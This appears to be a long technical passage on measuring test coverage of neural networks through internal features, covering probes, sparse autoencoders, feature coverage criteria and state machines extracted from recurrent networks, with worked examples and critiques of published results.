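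Human raters also checked the names by looking at the image patches that activated a neuron most and deciding whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters had already accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, they accepted the program's name 71% of the time and, on a second rating, the human description 91% of the time. The program therefore gave an accepted name to about 138 neurons, a little over half the layer. In the first layer, raters accepted its names for only 37% of the describable neurons, partly because Broden has few names for simple edges and patterns.

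One experiment bears on whether single neurons are the right place to look. The researchers mixed a layer's activations by a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a blend of all of them, and undid the rotation before the next layer. The network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Single neurons are therefore better than random directions, at least in that network. The experiment also means that two networks can behave identically while one has far more nameable neurons, so good performance in testing does not tell an engineer whether a neuron-by-neuron count will be readable. (DARPA's explainable AI programme helped fund the longer version of this study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).)

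### Training a probe for one concept

A probe can find a concept that several neurons represent together. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the usual form. An engineer collects examples with and without the concept, runs them through the finished network, and stores the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ from one layer for each. A training algorithm then looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that make

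$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)}}$$

close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the others. Only the probe learns, and the network itself does not change. The engineer checks the probe on examples held back from training and can repeat the procedure at other layers to see where it works best. With language models, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, researchers typically put a probe after every layer and have it predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

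Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat the probe's weights as a direction in activation space, which they call a concept activation vector. A tester can define a concept that the network's developers never considered, and in some of the paper's experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for "striped", scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). If a picture's activations are (2, 1), its projection onto the vector is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. With a threshold of 1.5, "striped" counts as present.

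The same direction gives a first indication of whether the output responds to the concept. Let $h_k(\mathbf{a})$ be the network's score for class $k$, as a function of the layer's activations. Its sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which that score rises when the activations move a little way along the vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$S = \nabla h_k(\mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept's score for "zebra" is 0.8. However, even two random sets of pictures will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

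This check does not show that the direction has the right name. Sorting pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO" put pinstripes in the top three places, presumably because of the suits in the training pictures. A probe for "person ahead" could similarly learn to detect pavements if every pedestrian in its training pictures was standing on one.

### Learning the features first and naming them later

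Probes require somebody to choose the concepts. Sparse autoencoders reverse the order. A training program takes a very large number of activation vectors from one layer and learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. It has to rebuild each vector from just a few of them. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use, the encoder computes $\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{a}W)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{z}W^\top$. Training minimises

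$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, or using them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation vector is (3, 1.1), then using the first direction twice and the third once gives (3, 1). The first term is then 0.01 and the second is $3\lambda$. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$.

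The result is a list of numbered features without names. To name one, a program collects the texts that activate it most and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. Feature 2039 in Li and colleagues' dictionary responded most to phrases about robbing banks and stealing from houses, and the language model summarised it as inquiries about robbery and burglary. The ten strongest examples for feature 46477 were all the word "According".

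### Turning names into a percentage

All of these methods produce a direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ for each concept $c$. For a single neuron it is the neuron's own axis, for a probe it is the weights, and for a sparse autoencoder it is a column of the encoder. With a threshold $\theta_c$, a concept is present in test $x$ when the projection is large enough:

$$z_c(x) = 1 \text{ if } \mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) > \theta_c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

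Concept coverage crosses this with the scenarios. Each item to cover is a triple $(s, c, b)$ of a scenario $s$, a concept $c$ and a value $b$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. If $F$ is the set of feasible triples, the coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$\text{CCov}(T) = \frac{|\{(s,c,b) \in F : \text{some } x \in T \text{ in scenario } s \text{ has } z_c(x) = b\}|}{|F|}$$

For the pedestrian table, this gives the same 4/6 as before. If the engineers exclude "pedestrian by day, concept absent" because it should never happen, coverage becomes 4/5. If they also decide that the concept can never activate in fog and exclude that triple, coverage rises to 4/4 and the score no longer reflects the most important finding. The score therefore depends on who decides what is feasible, and on whether "infeasible" means that a state cannot occur or only that nobody wants it to.

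No general method can determine this for a large network. Chip engineers write the exclusions by hand, and researchers could do the same for a few dozen concepts. For tens of thousands of features, they have used substitutes. Li and colleagues count a feature as feasible if it is active somewhere in a large reference collection of texts and a language model judges it relevant to the task. This is practical, but the denominator omits any state that never occurs in the collection, including the rare states a tester wants to know about.

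Counting every feature in the dictionary has the opposite fault. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured how many features were activated at least once as more prompts were added. In several dictionaries for a model's earliest layer, thousands of prompts activated more than 99% of the features, so this count approaches its maximum almost as easily as neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. At similar sample sizes, the percentage was lower in dictionaries for deeper layers, which is consistent with some features activating very rarely or never. A tester can't easily tell whether a feature that hasn't activated is rare or never activates at all.

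### Test criteria built on hidden features

Researchers began building coverage criteria on internal features before sparse autoencoders were common, generally without naming them. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, start from the complaint that neuron coverage treats all neurons alike, including those with little influence on the decision. Their method works backwards from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer. Neuron $j$ in layer $i$ receives the relevance

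$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{a_{ij}\,w_{ijk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{ij'}\,w_{ij'k} + \epsilon}\, R_{i+1,k}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is its activation, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the neuron above has relevance 2.4, and two neurons feed it, one with activation 0.9 and weight 1, the other with activation 0.5 and weight 3. Their contributions are 0.9 and 1.5, so the less active neuron receives more of the relevance.

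The program adds up relevance over the training set, keeps the $m$ most important neurons, and groups each neuron's activations into clusters. Coverage is the share of cluster combinations, with one cluster per neuron, that the tests have produced. Six neurons with three clusters each give $3^6 = 729$ combinations. Each test produces exactly one combination, so reaching 100% takes at least 729 tests, and nobody has established that all 729 combinations are possible.

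Gerasimou and colleagues tested the criterion on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and road images, using networks that included the driving network Dave-2. They report that coverage differed between the original tests and adversarial examples, and take this as a sign that the criterion responds to defects. This is weak evidence on its own, because Ren and colleagues later found that harmless changes to texts can raise coverage under neuron-based criteria almost as much as harmful ones. The important neurons also have no labels saying what they represent. An engineer might learn that no test had put neuron 17 in its top cluster while neuron 40 was in its lowest, but would still have to work out what sort of road would produce that combination.

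Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), a group at Liverpool, instead build features from combinations of neurons. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, they apply standard statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, to each layer's activations on the training data. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They use a few such directions as the layer's hidden features and divide each feature's range into intervals. The features then form a Bayesian network, a diagram with tables that give the probability of each interval for every combination of intervals in the previous layer.

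Feature coverage is the average, over all features $f$, of the share of intervals that the tests reach often enough:

$$\text{BFCov}(T) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{f \in V} \frac{\text{intervals of } f \text{ that at least a share } \varepsilon \text{ of tests fall in}}{\text{all intervals of } f}$$

where $V$ is the set of features. A second score, feature-dependence coverage, checks the tables. It asks whether the tests have shown each interval together with each combination of intervals in the layer before, and excuses intervals that the first score already counts as missed. The paper's example has three layers with two features each and two intervals per feature. The tests reach all 12 intervals, so feature coverage is 100%. Each of the four features in the later layers has a table of $2 \times 4 = 8$ entries, and in two of the tables one entry is missing, so dependence coverage is 30/32, or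 about 94%. Berthier and colleagues regard the first score as a counterpart of neuron coverage and the second as a counterpart of MC/DC.

The tables grow quickly. If a layer has ten features with five intervals each, every interval in the next layer has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, combinations to cover. To fill a gap, the program picks a missing interval or combination, calculates the smallest change to an existing picture that should produce it, and runs the network on the changed picture to check. Like DeepXplore's search, this method stays close to existing pictures.

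The authors describe this as a move from structural to semantic coverage. That description holds only if the directions of greatest variation correspond to things people would recognise, which the authors explicitly assume. A principal component of a driving network's activations might represent brightness alone or a blend of brightness, traffic and road width.

Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, weighted each feature by how much the Bayesian network's probabilities shift when that feature is perturbed. Weighted coverage was higher than unweighted coverage, and the search remained as effective at finding adversarial examples. Only the second result is evidence about the quality of the tests, because changing the weights can raise a coverage score without improving the tests. The useful change is that the search targets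 the most important features first.

Other criteria count routes through a network. *NPC* (Xie, 2022) builds a graph of a network's decision logic and counts the paths that tests take through it. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a criterion that counts cause-and-effect relations between parts of a network. It also notes that coverage research seldom deals with models that generate text or images.

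### Sparse features as a checklist

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to apply coverage to language models, mostly to measure benchmarks and training data. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for concepts that standard tests miss. They averaged each concept's activation over the words of each question, so that long questions didn't dominate, then summed these averages over the benchmark and divided by the same total for the average concept. A score of 1 means average coverage, and a score near zero means the concept is missing.

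They used a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias. The benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Every benchmark but one missed at least 30% of all concepts, which is not necessarily a fault, since a mathematics test need not cover unrelated subjects. They therefore used a second language model to identify missing concepts that should have been in scope. For Social IQA, a benchmark about social situations, it identified instructions about how someone should behave.

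A similar analysis of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, found that compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts. The list of projects is consistent with this, since none of the twelve that SWE-Bench draws on is a compiler or a security tool. A reader could have noticed the gap from that list, but the program detected it without anyone specifying what to look for.

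The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. They can also average the model's results over the questions in which a concept is active. By this measure, Llama did worst on concepts such as politely rejecting an inappropriate request. A tester could use these averages to decide where to write more tests, although a low average may only mean that the concept tends to come up in hard questions.

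Li and colleagues went on to fill the gaps, in training data. Their score, feature activation coverage, is

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{reference}}|}$$

where $F_{\text{data}}$ is the set of task-relevant features that the training examples activate above a threshold, and $F_{\text{reference}}$ is the same for the reference collection. (As written, the ratio could exceed 1 if the examples activate a relevant feature that the reference collection doesn't.) For each missing feature, a language model writes a few candidate texts from the feature's label. The program picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, shows both to the language model as a good and a bad example, and has it write more. It keeps only new texts that activate the feature. This is the verification loop from hole to targeted test, with training examples in place of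 tests.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting data for several tasks:

| Training data | Toxicity detection | Judging answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 | 5.2 |
| Best rival method on each task | 58.8 | 72.8 | 11.1 |
| Texts for missing features | 62.6 | 76.2 | 21.3 |

The columns show the area under the precision-recall curve, accuracy, and the share of wins against GPT-4-Turbo, all in percent. On toxicity, the lead over the best rival is smaller than the reported variation of either method (about 4 points each). In another experiment in the same paper, the same model started from the same 39.0 but reached only 49.1 with texts made in this way, so the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

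Across datasets for the toxicity task, coverage and performance had a correlation of 0.95. A second experiment is more convincing, because datasets differ in many ways besides coverage. The researchers kept the number of synthetic texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features those texts addressed from 30% to 100%. Performance rose at each step, so the improvement did not come from having more data, and the features were worth covering, at least for training.

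Training on features from another network also worked. Features from Llama improved Qwen2-7B by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than Qwen's own features did. Bohacek and colleagues likewise found similar themes when they analysed the benchmarks with the dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2. Both groups count this as a strength, which it is for choosing texts, but it is a problem for internal-state coverage. If one network's features serve about as well for another network, the count probably measures variety in the texts more than anything particular to the network under test. It would not find the fog problem, which is specific to one network. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) goes further in that direction. It selects training images by their common and rare features, and by default takes those features from CLIP, a ready-made model of images and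 text.

### The missing comparison with input coverage

None of these studies appears to have compared its criterion with plain input coverage at an equal test budget. Such an experiment would give two groups of engineers the same number of tests, have one group fill gaps in internal features and the other fill gaps in a list of situations such as weather, road type and traffic, and count the distinct faults each group found. Alshareef compared one internal criterion with another. Li and colleagues come closest, reporting that measures of variety in words, grammar and general-purpose embeddings correlated only weakly with improvement. However, their result concerns training data, and those measures are a weaker baseline than a list of situations written by people who know the task.

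*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposes an automatic alternative, which learns a compact model of the input space from the training data and measures coverage on that model. It doesn't require access to the tested network's internals or names for them. Nobody has yet compared counting internal features with testing from a good list of situations, so an engineer with a fixed budget has no evidence that counting features finds more faults.

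### What the dictionary misses

A sparse autoencoder does not reconstruct activations perfectly, and a concept in the part it loses cannot count as covered. Researchers measure how much the reconstruction preserves in two ways, both of which appear in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. To calculate loss recovered, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the original activations and check how well the network still performs. If the network's prediction error is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the layer's activations replaced by zeros, and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is 4.5 out of 5.0, or 90%.

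A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the reconstruction error for a dictionary of $n$ features is best described by a curve of the form

$$E(n) = c + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

in which the second part shrinks as the dictionary grows but the constant $c$ remains. The paper divides the unexplained part into features that the dictionary has not learned yet, error that one can predict from the activations with a linear formula, and error that one cannot. Only the first would go away with a bigger dictionary of the same kind.

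In practice, people lose more of the variance by naming only some of the features than by using the autoencoder. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, as it completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The whole dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance, though a high figure is easier to reach when all the sentences follow one pattern. The 15 features that Munigety could match to particular names explained 31%. Tests could turn all 15 on and off and so reach 100% coverage of the named features, but that figure would leave out more than two thirds of the variance.

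A dictionary can also make familiar concepts harder to find. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that summarises satellite data as vectors, and counted how many of 159 known classes at least one feature could detect at least roughly. The original vector components detected 151 and principal components 153, while various sparse autoencoders detected between 111 and 146. The test covered only one model and used a lenient threshold, but it is a reason to try the simpler methods first.

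The list of features is unstable. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for "person" and a larger one splits it into "adult" and "child". Tests that include only adults would cover every person feature in the first dictionary but only half of them in the second. Bohacek and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in real dictionaries, where a Llama feature for explaining how long something takes corresponded to a broader Gemma feature for dates and number sequences. They claim agreement only at the level of themes and describe earlier evidence on stability as mixed. Even two dictionaries for the same network may differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says in its subtitle that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A coverage percentage therefore applies only to the dictionary used to calculate it, and engineers who retrain the dictionary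 along with the network cannot compare the new figure with the old one.

Labels are least reliable when a feature is only weakly active. The language model that writes a label is usually given only the strongest examples, ten per feature in Li and colleagues' case, and Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of activations. But counting coverage requires a decision about every test, including those where the feature is weakly active. A feature that responds strongly to pedestrians might respond a little to lamp posts, and with a low threshold a street of lamp posts would count as "person ahead, present". Li and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 1 to 2 improved their results, probably by removing weak and noisy activations, while a threshold of 4 left too few features to work with.

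Strong activations can also mislead. Bohacek and colleagues found a feature labeled as image contrast adjustment in a model that cannot process images. The feature responded to editing scripts and tutorials. Researchers cannot directly measure how well a dictionary's features match meaningful concepts, so the standard benchmark, SAEBench, uses six indirect measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions whether those measures can be trusted.

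Finally, all these methods can miss a concept that nobody thought to name. Network Dissection gives a low score to a neuron whose concept is absent from Broden, however clear the concept would be to a person. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, with probes, several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the decisive one is still undiscovered. It proposes measuring explanation completeness by testing how well the network's predictions can be recovered from the concept scores alone. A poor result would mean that something important is missing from the list, but engineers would still have to find out what. This check is worth running before reporting a coverage figure.

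Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, so they can find ones that people didn't expect. But they can only find concepts the network represents, so Hollander's objection to neuron coverage still applies. A network trained without examples of left-hand traffic probably has no feature for it.

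## Checking a simpler model in the network's place

Counting features still leaves engineers testing the network one input at a time. Hollander would have preferred a written description, such as a set of rules, of how a learned system would behave in every case. In Foretellix's *Machine learning verification and explainable AI* (2016), he conceded that this was probably not achievable in general. People had tried to turn networks' weights into readable rules, but the results were approximate and the methods scaled badly. He saw more hope in special cases. If a system behaves roughly like a state machine, a second learning program could infer that machine from sequences of inputs and outputs and display it.

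A state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every state and input. Engineers can draw it and count how many of its states and transitions their tests have reached. Because the number of states is limited, they can often check a requirement against every possible sequence of inputs. These results apply to the network only if the state machine agrees with it.

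### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a state machine through two types of query. A membership query checks whether a given sequence belongs to the set the machine should accept. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a sequence the machine misclassifies.

Suppose a network reads a sequence of events, each a press of a lamp's button or a pause, and outputs whether the lamp is on. The lamp starts off, and every press switches it. The network should learn the language consisting of all sequences that leave the lamp on, which a machine with two states, on and off, can recognise. But no sequence in the training data had more than two presses, and the network outputs "off" for any sequence with more.

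1. The learner tries the empty sequence and gets "off". This is its starting state.
2. It tries each event from there. A pause gives "off" again, so it adds nothing. A press gives "on", so it adds a second state.
3. It tries each event from the new state. A pause leaves the output at "on", and another press gives "off", which looks like a return to the start.
4. It proposes a machine with two states in which each press switches the lamp.
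5. The equivalence query produces a counterexample, three presses. The machine outputs "on" and the network outputs "off".
6. The learner looks for two situations that it has wrongly merged. It finds that no presses and two presses both give "off", but that one more press has a different effect in each case.

| Events so far | Network's output | Output after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| None | off | on |
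| One press | on | off |
| Two presses | off | off |

The learner splits the merged state and proposes a machine with three states. The next equivalence query finds no difference between this machine and the network, so the learner stops. With a correct network, it would have stopped at step 4. An engineer who expected two states and got three has found the bug, and can see from the drawing that the network stops tracking presses correctly after the second one.

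### Searching for counterexamples in recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state vector $h$ from each step to the next:

$$h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next item and $g$ is the function the network has learned. A classifier then accepts or rejects the sequence based on the latest vector. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many sequences. Trying random sequences can take a long time to find a disagreement if the network and the machine rarely differ.

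The researchers search with the help of a rough second model, which divides the space of state vectors into regions, starting with a single region for the whole space. The program then explores the network and the proposed machine side by side, beginning with the shortest sequences. If they classify a sequence differently, that sequence is the counterexample.

The program may also find that one region corresponds to two different states of the proposed machine. It then picks a continuation on which those two states should behave differently and runs it on the network. If the machine's prediction was wrong, the program has a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, so the program splits it in two and starts exploring again.

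Each split adds only one region, which requires much less computation than an older method that cuts every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals before it starts. The older method was demonstrated on networks with 8 hidden values, but with hundreds of values it produces far too many regions to explore.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because it has been checked against the network. But Weiss and colleagues point out that the search can end while differences remain, because it stops when the machine matches the rough model, which may be wrong in the same places. For some networks the search ran for a long time and produced machines with more than 30,000 states, so they set limits on time or size and kept the last machine proposed. They report that these machines still generalised well to their networks.

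Extraction also found sequences that some networks trained on simple languages got wrong, even though those networks had scored 100% on both their training and test data. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2024) describes these as cases where the network had failed to learn the intended generalisation. Such failures are the best argument for using the method in testing, because an engineer can confirm each one by running the network once, even if the extracted machine is inaccurate elsewhere. Finding no fault in the extracted machine is much weaker evidence that the network is correct, since the network's faults may be in behaviour that the machine leaves out.

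Hollander's car is a poor candidate for this method because L* has to try each possible input from each state, which is practical for presses and pauses but not for camera images. Some recurrent networks may also do things that no finite machine can. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) cites work suggesting that these networks can behave like machines with counters. Checking that brackets match at any depth of nesting, for example, requires a count with no upper limit, so a machine with a fixed number of states will fail at some depth.

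### Counting states and transitions

When the inputs are continuous, researchers can build the machine from recorded activations instead. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, did this for speech recognition. Counting neurons is awkward for such a network, because treating each time step as another layer gives long recordings more layers than short ones, and the total to be covered changes with every input. Their method works as follows:

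1. Run the training recordings through the network and save the state vector at each step.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce each vector to $k$ directions.
3. Divide each direction into $m$ equal intervals, which gives a grid of $m^k$ cells. Each cell is an abstract state.
4. Draw a transition between two cells if any recording moved from one to the other, and note how often this happened.

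With three directions and ten intervals, there are 1,000 cells. The same six researchers later developed the idea into a tool called DeepStellar. If $\hat{S}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of cells that the training data visited and $\hat{S}_T$ the set that the tests visited, basic state coverage is

$$\text{BSCov}(T) = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_{\text{train}}|}{|\hat{S}_{\text{train}}|}$$

Transition coverage is the same ratio for transitions between cells. Suppose the training data visited four cells and made six different transitions between them. Tests that reach all four cells but make only three of those transitions have 100% state coverage and 50% transition coverage. Other versions give more weight to rare states and transitions, or count cells just outside the region the training data occupied.

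A grid machine can permit sequences that the network never produces. If one recording went from cell 1 to cell 2, and another went from cell 2 to cell 3, the machine allows the sequence 1, 2, 3. But the vectors that reach cell 2 from cell 1 may all lie in a part of cell 2 from which the network never moves to cell 3. The machine also lacks any transition absent from the training data. It can therefore be used to count what tests have reached, but a proof about the machine would not be a proof about the network.

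Du and colleagues used the counts to guide a search. Their program altered recordings in eight ways, such as adding background noise or changing the volume. It reported an altered recording as a failure if the transcription was very different from the correct one. Otherwise, if the recording raised coverage, the program kept it for further changes. They conclude that pursuing coverage helped find defects in a speech-to-text system. However, the cells have no names, so a gap in coverage is as hard to interpret as one in Gerasimou and colleagues' clusters.

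Golshanrad and Faghih replaced the grid with clustering, which groups vectors that lie close together. They also proposed four metrics for judging an extracted machine, all based on where the training sequences end. Let $n_{i\ell}$ be the number of sequences that end in state $i$ and to which the network gives label $\ell$. Let $N$ be the number of sequences, $M$ the number of states in which at least one sequence ends, and $L$ the set of labels. Then

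$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_\ell n_{i\ell}, \qquad \text{Richness} = \frac{N}{M}, \qquad \text{Scale} = \frac{M}{|L|}$$

and Goodness is $\text{Purity}^{10} \times \text{Richness}$. If 90 sequences labeled "3" and 10 labeled "8" end in the same state, 90 of the 100 count towards purity. The tenth power makes goodness collapse when purity is low. A scale of 1 would be ideal, with one final state for each label.

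They tested this on handwritten digits, which the network reads row by row, and on eight spoken commands such as "stop" and "left". The networks had one recurrent layer of 64 units. LSTM and GRU are two common designs for such a layer:

| Task and network | Method | States | Purity | Richness | Goodness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LSTM | DeepStellar | 655 | 76% | 163 | 10.7 | 36.8 |
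| Digits, LSTM | DeepCover | 25 | 93% | 2,500 | 1,236.7 | 2.4 |
| Digits, GRU | DeepStellar | 7 | 19% | 15,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Digits, GRU | DeepCover | 25 | 97% | 3,000 | 2,267.6 | 2 |
| Commands, LSTM | DeepStellar | 187,660 | 99% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 561 |
| Commands, LSTM | DeepCover | 25 | 93% | 256 | 129 | 3.1 |
| Commands, GRU | DeepStellar | 14 | 36% | 1,280 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Commands, GRU | DeepCover | 15 | 98% | 427 | 337 | 2 |

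The machines with 15 or 25 states are easier to look at than one with 187,660, but the four metrics amount to only two separate measurements. Richness times scale is always $N/|L|$, which is 6,000 for the digits with every method, so a better score on one means a better score on the other. Only purity relates to how well a machine agrees with the network. Engineers who predicted the network's answer from the final state alone would be right for 93% to 98% of the training examples, and the method used those same examples to define the states.

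The machine also can't replace the network, because Golshanrad and Faghih define its transitions by running the original network and seeing which cluster the next vector falls in. The machine only records which clusters the network's vectors have fallen in, so engineers have to run the network again to find out what would happen next.

The paper claims to have proved statistically that its coverage criteria are related to the network's error rate. The experiment used 1,000 test suites of 1,000 altered inputs each. For each criterion, the researchers took the inputs that fell in the area it counts, such as states where no training sequence had ended, and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on whole suites. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are likely to have come from the same distribution.

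For that criterion, called new final state coverage, the difference was significant in all ten combinations of task, network and extraction method. For coverage of states where training sequences had ended, it was significant in only six of the ten, although the text lists this criterion among the consistent ones. A significant result means the network is either more or less accurate in the area than overall, and with 1,000 suites even a small difference can be significant. Testers want to know whether suites with higher coverage find more errors, and a significant result does not show that.

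More practically, the machine helped predict errors on individual inputs. A decision tree, given six facts about an input's path through the machine, scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With DeepStellar's states, the range was 0.79 to 0.87. About 78% of the tree's information came from one fact, the share of training examples in the final state to which the network had given the same label. The probability of the whole path contributed less than 1%. The predictions therefore depended mostly on the region where the network ended up, and hardly at all on the order in which it passed through the states.

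LUNA, a framework that Song and colleagues published in 2023, applies the method to language models. It groups a model's internal vectors into abstract states, connects them by transition probabilities, and scores each state for some aspect of trustworthiness, such as whether the output is made up. The method suits recurrent networks better because they carry all information about earlier input in one state vector, whereas a transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw on every earlier word directly. Two texts may therefore have nearly the same vector at the current word but continue differently because of something ten pages earlier, and a state machine built from those vectors would not capture the difference.

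### What agreement on samples is worth

Suppose engineers have a simple model $g$ of a network $f$, and have proved that $g$ always obeys some rule, such as braking for a pedestrian within 20 metres. For inputs drawn at random from the conditions they care about,

$$P(f \text{ breaks the rule}) \le P(g \text{ breaks the rule}) + P(f \text{ and } g \text{ disagree})$$

The proof makes the first term on the right zero, so only the second remains. If engineers run both models on $n$ random inputs and the models never disagree, they can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 inputs, that is one in a thousand. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the models could still disagree 36 times an hour.

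The engineers could have got the same figure by checking the rule directly on the network for the same 3,000 inputs. Proving the rule on $g$ first does not improve the bound, but a single comparison of $g$ with the network serves for every rule, including rules written later. The figure holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If the sample contains no fog, the two models may disagree on every foggy input.

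A proved bound is different. Suppose that the models output a braking score, that the car brakes if it is positive, and that someone has proved

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in some region}$$

If $g$'s score is at least 0.5 throughout the region and $\eta$ is 0.3, then $f$'s score is at least 0.2 and the car brakes. This holds for every input in the region, however rare. If $\eta$ is 0.6, the bound doesn't guarantee braking, even if the two models are nearly always closer than that. Proving the bound also requires reasoning about the whole network over the whole region, which the simpler model was meant to avoid.

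### Building the simple model into the network

One way round the problem is to make the simple model part of the system, so that there is no gap to measure. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, a paper from a 2025 workshop, train several small networks alongside a large one. Each answers yes or no, and the system's answer is

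$$y = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n, x_{nn})$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the answers of the small networks, $x_{nn}$ is the answer of the large one, and 1 means yes. A single yes from any small network therefore settles the matter.

The plan is to convert each small network into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input that always come in the same order. Once a program has built the chart, it can quickly answer questions about every possible input. Suppose the chart proves that one small network in a loan-approval system ignores the applicant's sex. If that network approves a woman, it would also approve a man with the same details, and so would the whole system. This guarantee for the whole system is exact and requires no sampling.

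The guarantee carries over from the small networks to the system in only one direction. Suppose instead that the small networks provably never approve an applicant without an income. The large network still might, so this doesn't prove that the system never will. When only the large network approves an applicant, the system can flag the decision for a person to review. Brassart and Simon leave an equivalent for refusals to further work.

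The method was tested on four tables of data about people. With one small network, it accounted for between 75% (on Compas, a dataset about reoffending) and 94% (on Adult, which is about income) of the positive cases that the system recognised. With three small networks, it accounted for 87% to 97%.

The paper's claim that this does not reduce accuracy is slightly overstated. In the main comparison, on the Adult data, an ordinary network gave a yes to 22% of the people who should have got a no, while the combined system did so for 34%. The design carries this risk because the large network cannot correct a mistaken yes from a small one.

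Building the charts is also expensive. The researchers timed it for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons:

| Yes-or-no inputs | Average time to build the chart (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 3.54 |
| 20 | 102.5 |
| 25 | 2,693 |

Building the chart took under two minutes with 20 inputs and about 45 minutes with 25. At the same rate of growth, 30 inputs would take most of a day. The Adult data has 113 inputs after conversion to yes-or-no form, and the paper does not report a building time for it. Nor does it report proving fairness or any other property of the trained systems. The 94% is the share of decisions to which a proof could apply if someone built the chart and the property was true.

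### Writing rules about concepts

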